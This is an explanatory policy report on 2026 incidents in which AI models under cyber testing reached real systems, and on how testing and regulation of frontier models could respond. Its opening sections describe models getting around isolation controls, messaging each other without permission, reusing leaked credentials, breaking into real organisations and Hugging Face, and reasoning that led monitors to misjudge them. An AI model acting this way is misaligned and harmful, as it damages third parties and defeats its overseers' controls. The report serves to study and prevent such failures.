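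Irregular had not meant to give the models in its test environment internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In one scenario, the target company's invented name matched a real web address, and several models attacked the real site. Anthropic found this incident and two others by searching 141,006 past runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real website from Irregular's environment.

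The separate Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and communicated with each other without permission. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

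A standard needs several layers of protection. A rule against open internet access would probably have prevented UK AISI's incident, and a check before each run could have prevented Irregular's. Neither would have been enough at OpenAI, whose models used previously unknown software flaws to get through a barrier the company had tested.

### Before the run

The tester and the developer should first agree in writing on what the model may attack and what it can reach. Anthropic attributes the open connection at Irregular, the evaluator, partly to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* promises a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with customers.

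The model needs to know the limits too. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It wants them to phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so a model that reached a real website had some reason to think the site was part of the simulation. An instruction still applies even if someone has left the connection open by mistake.

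But instructions alone are weak protection. UK AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the internet. Anthropic later reran parts of Mythos 5's incident with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but kept taking offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

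Testers therefore also need a technical barrier and need to check that it works. Anthropic's default is a hardened, isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and it asks testers to verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment. Irregular wants to repeat its checks because people constantly register new web addresses, so an invented company name that was safe last month may now belong to someone. Testers could use an address ending reserved for testing, such as ".test", but a model might recognise it and conclude that nothing it does is real.

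Checking that each task has a solution makes a test safer and helps to make its score valid. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. When testers need tasks that nobody has solved, they should give the model an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is now training models to report broken tasks or stop safely.

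Credentials need similar care. In UK AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public during another run. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that testers can quickly revoke. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends giving agents only the access they need and, where possible, using infrastructure only once. Testers can't revoke a stranger's password that a model finds online, so the scope should also forbid using it.

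### During the run

Nobody was watching the runs closely enough as they happened. UK AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, and Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. If a reviewer had read a random 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, the chance of seeing any of the six bad ones would have been about 6%. Reading 10% would have raised it to only 47%.

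Live monitoring of a cyber test is difficult because ordinary security tools also flag the attacks the model is supposed to make. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of incident-free runs would stop about 100 of them for each real incident. Judging where a model's traffic is going is usually easier than judging what the model intends, so testers could automatically block every address outside an approved list and use a language model, backed by a person, for ambiguous cases.

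A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident at Irregular, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which block actions, caught such behaviour reliably. OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors partly by using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may be different.

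An alert helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI fixed some flaws and resumed its cyber tests, and by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a good rule because it makes staff pause when they are unsure. A standard should also require testers to try out the shutdown procedure beforehand, as the Australian guidance recommends, and to fix and recheck the barrier before they restart.

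### Notice and shared reports

The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed that its models had broken in, so without a warning they would not have known to replace the credentials the models had taken. Anthropic identified the incidents on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the three organisations the following Monday, though it had trouble reaching the third. A weekend is too long to leave stolen credentials in use, so a standard should require testers to warn victims as soon as they can identify them, even if the investigation has barely begun.

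Others also need to know when a test affects real systems. According to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, UK AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it detected the activity but told OpenAI only on 3 August, six days later. Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. A shared channel for reporting unexplained attacks by AI agents might have led developers to check their own tests sooner.

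The American agencies' guide, published in October, treats coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as separate practices. It also defines a near-miss as a case where no control incident occurred but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Reports of near-misses would be especially useful because they could alert other testers to a weakness before it causes harm.

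Some proposed reporting rules would not cover the incidents described here, because all of them happened during tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a draft bill, dated 13 July, that would require reports of certain serious events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". An exemption makes sense for what a model does inside a simulation, but not once the model reaches someone else's computer.

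First reports can also be wrong. Anthropic initially described the events at Irregular as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario and sees nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

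An independent investigator could try to reconcile such accounts. METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

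### Realism against containment

The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that UK AISI had not restricted its agents' network access at all. Given that the classifiers were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" (Willison, 2026). UK AISI says in its report that such settings were common practice and that the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, but it admits that it was too slow to revisit this judgement.

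Irregular still defends controlled internet access for some tests, because real attackers have it. This is a fair point, but whether a test needs access depends on what the model would use it for. UK AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but testers can copy many tools into a sealed environment beforehand. They can also build imitation websites and email accounts. The sealed environment would then mainly lack tools and information that nobody expected the model to need.

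Testers could measure that loss without open internet access by running the model through the same range twice, once sealed with a large stock of tools and once with monitored access to a short list of sites. If the model did about as well in both, there would be little reason to connect it. If it did much better with access, the tester would have a specific reason to allow access and would know what to monitor.

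Containment has not prevented useful testing so far. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. Two months later, AISI published its Zero Energy results, which were among the most informative of the year. Anthropic has also resumed outside cyber tests under its new rules.

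Careful containment takes time, and Irregular says evaluators usually have only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Longer testing periods would therefore make tests safer as well as more accurate. Evaluators can reserve the strictest precautions for capable agents with tools, since a model answering multiple-choice questions cannot attack anyone.

### Who should pay for the damage

The American practices are voluntary, so they do not entitle victims to anything. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed.

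A good argument for making the evaluator liable is that it builds the environment and can check it most easily. But a small evaluator might be unable to pay for a serious breach, or might stop running dangerous tests. The developer usually has more money, agrees to reduce the model's safeguards and benefits from the results. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement is about repairs, not paying damages. However, if developers always paid, evaluators would have less reason to be careful.

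If a hired evaluator's test harms someone, the developer could compensate the victim first and then recover some or all of the money from the evaluator if it had broken the agreed rules. The victim would not have to work out which company had misconfigured the network. The written scope and the record of the isolation check would help the companies settle any dispute, and insurance could cover what a small evaluator can't afford.

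A government institute that designs its own test should bear the cost of any damage itself. UK AISI chose to open the internet connection in its test, and if developers had to pay for such choices, they would have a reason to stop providing models without safeguards. A tester should not be excused because the victim had weak security. Irregular notes that the site its models attacked lacked several common protections, but the site's owner had never agreed to take part in a test.

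## Whether testing should be required and what a bad result should trigger

An American developer can refuse to let CAISI or the NSA test a new model, and no federal law requires a particular response to a bad result. In the European Union, a developer that sells one of the most capable models must evaluate it, and the European Commission can have it taken off the market. American state laws are stricter than federal law but less strict than EU law.

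| Arrangement | What it obliges a developer to do | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements and Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to take part | The developer decides, though officials may press it to wait |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report to the EU's AI Office | The developer must hold the model back until it judges the risks acceptable; the Commission can restrict or recall it |
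| California and New York law | Publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose risk assessments | The developer applies its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking the law |

### What the EU's code requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers such models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this part would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

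Appendix 3 of the code requires evaluations to have three qualities. Internal validity means that a result is accurate within the test. A developer can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs, checks for contamination and close reading of logs. External validity means that the result holds in real use. For this, the developer might document how the test differs from real conditions, as UK AISI did for its undefended cyber range. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can have an outsider repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office enough material to check it.

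The code sets no minimum number of questions or runs, so the AI Office has to judge whether each test was large enough.

Developers must also try as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the attackers they are worried about would. For the theft of model weights, the code describes one kind of attacker as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It gives no such figures for attackers trying to draw out dangerous abilities, so developers choose the attacker when they write their risk scenarios. A developer that considers only amateurs can therefore run a much weaker test.

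Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is when the model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

Under the code, evaluators must not depend financially on the developer. The code does not specify whether an ordinary fee counts as dependence, which matters because OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. Evaluators should get adequate time, computing power and engineering help, and, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. But "adequate" and "appropriate" are flexible. Charnock and colleagues match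 their three access levels to three standards in the code's definition of "appropriate". They match the lowest standard, "best practice", to black-box access.

After release, developers must give some outside evaluators free access. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are stronger than those in OpenAI's published contract terms for testing unreleased models, but the limit on delays doesn't cover tests before release.

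The developer decides what to do with the results. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one higher than the model has reached, and add a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess it again.

The developer must send the AI Office a report by the day of release, explaining why it decided to release the model and what would invalidate that reasoning. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release. The code therefore requires developers to test a model before release but not to get the AI Office's approval.

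### How the AI Office can enforce it

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself, either because the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to run these tests and can request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can make the developer's promises legally binding.

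Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it must show in another way that it meets the same legal duties.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. It made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about the incidents in which their models attacked real organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether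 the Act applies. Formal cases could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the code had wanted 100 in the safety unit. Those 38 people would have to judge whether each developer's tests were large, hard and realistic enough, because the code doesn't specify what counts as enough.

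### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe any test or require outside testing.

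Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fines give developers an incentive to commit to less in their frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version that passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The state later removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a "single incident".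 The risk of a model helping with thousands of small thefts might therefore not count, however large the total loss.

Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed any comparable law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals for frontier AI as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

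The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which included independent audits and based developers' duties on their size. That version would also have overridden some new state laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a model even though the law would not specify what result a model must achieve.

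Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and developers could release several generations of models in that time.

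If the regulator fell behind, the FRONTIER Act would let a model go on sale unless someone stopped it, while the MONITOR Act would delay even a harmless one. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that another proposed testing requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. CAISI is small, so either bill would need much more money to work as intended.

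### How precise developers' thresholds are

California's law relies on thresholds that developers set themselves, as does the EU's code to a large extent. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could close much of the gap without new research.

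All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks described major steps, such as a pause, only as something the company "may consider" or would take "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who could veto a release. The researchers judged written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they used a standard borrowed from nuclear power, which is hard for a young industry to meet. But the vague wording is a problem by any standard, because nobody can check whether a company kept a promise to "consider" something.

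Stelling and colleagues want each danger threshold paired with a required level of protection. For example, a developer could commit to two numerical standards that an outsider could check. If a model took over a defended test network in more than 5% of attempts, the developer would delay release until a specified team of attackers had failed to break the safeguards in 200 hours of work.

A threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 50% on a set of 100 tasks and the model scores 45%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 55%. The developer can release the model if only the score has to be below the limit, but not if the whole interval does. With 600 tasks and the same score, the top of the interval would be about 49%, and the model would pass the stricter rule too. The stricter rule therefore rewards developers for running larger tests, instead of letting them benefit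 from small ones. The EU's code requires a safety margin but lets the developer choose its size.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

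OpenAI agreed to a staged release, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. The government had not published a threshold, so other developers could not tell from the decision how capable a model had to be to get the same treatment.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

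This is the best public example of a developer giving up a planned release because of its own tests. It is good evidence that voluntary standards can have an effect, but the developer was under unusual scrutiny, and its models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. No law would have stopped another American developer from releasing a model with the same results.

The right response to a bad result depends on what the test measured. If a model is dangerously good at hacking, the developer can give it to defenders first and test its safeguards more thoroughly. If an outside team breaks the safeguards, the developer can repair them and ask the team to try again. If the model deceives people or exceeds its instructions, limiting access helps less because approved partners would face the same behaviour, so the developer has to retrain the model or withhold it.

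### The case for flexibility and speed

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned after the GPT-5.6 request that restricting access to the best American models would undermine the country's strategy for beating China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models in two cybersecurity evaluations. If so, holding back an American model protects people less, since attackers could use a Chinese one.

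The effect of testing on a company's competitive position depends on how long it delays a release. The EU's code suggests 20 business days, or about a month, for most evaluations. That delay is modest for a company with a long lead, but it would take up a large part of a lead of only three or four months.

Rules can also go out of date. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He favours competing independent verifiers over detailed rules. Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors, told Axios that developers might "game" any benchmark that regulators relied on. Both concerns are good reasons not to write particular tests into law, because they would be slow to replace. A law can instead require valid tests and leave the methods to guidance, as the EU did.

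Some investors and executives object more to unpredictability than to regulation. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A company can plan for a 30-day review with a published threshold, but not for a phone call from the White House in launch week. This complaint is an argument for rules, though critics of regulation often make it alongside the argument about speed.

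### The case for compulsion

Competition gives each developer a reason to test less. A company that delays a model for a month may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors' models, a practice they warn could weaken standards across the industry. A legal minimum would remove part of this pressure because competitors would have to meet it too.

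Voluntary schemes tend to miss the companies that most need checking, because a developer with poor safeguards has the most to lose from a test. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, though this does not prove that its tests are worse. European law still covers Meta, but in the United States a developer that rejects a voluntary review avoids it entirely.

The power to require testing works only if regulators use it. Before the AI Office's powers took effect, SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission to act early. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced a large fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

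The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the trade group NetChoice as saying that the audits in the Great American AI Act could put trade secrets at risk. This objection applies more to careless handling of data than to testing itself, because developers already share sensitive details with evaluators under contract.

### What evidence would decide between them

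The most useful evidence would show whether developers keep to their thresholds when doing so is expensive. The AI Office can collect this evidence because signatories must send it their unredacted frameworks and log every change. It could count how often a developer loosened a threshold shortly before a model reached it, or shortly after a competitor released something better. If developers rarely did this, published frameworks with outside checks might be enough, but if they did it often, someone else should set the thresholds.

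Researchers could also compare developers that accept outside testing with those that decline it, recording how long outside testers had, what flaws they found, and how many the developer fixed before release. Companies that volunteer may be more careful anyway, so following the same company before and after testing became a legal requirement would be more informative. But other changes, such as the incidents of summer 2026, could still explain part of any improvement.

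To estimate the drawbacks of requiring approval, a regulator could apply a proposed threshold to models that are already public. Using only the test results available before each release, it would identify which models the rule would have delayed, then examine what happened after they were released. A rule that would have delayed ten models, nine of which caused no serious harm, might still be worthwhile if the delays were short and the tenth model did great damage. But if a developer added safeguards because of the same tests, a lack of harm would not show that a delay was unnecessary. The regulator would therefore need to know which safeguards each developer added after seeing its results, and developers rarely publish that information.
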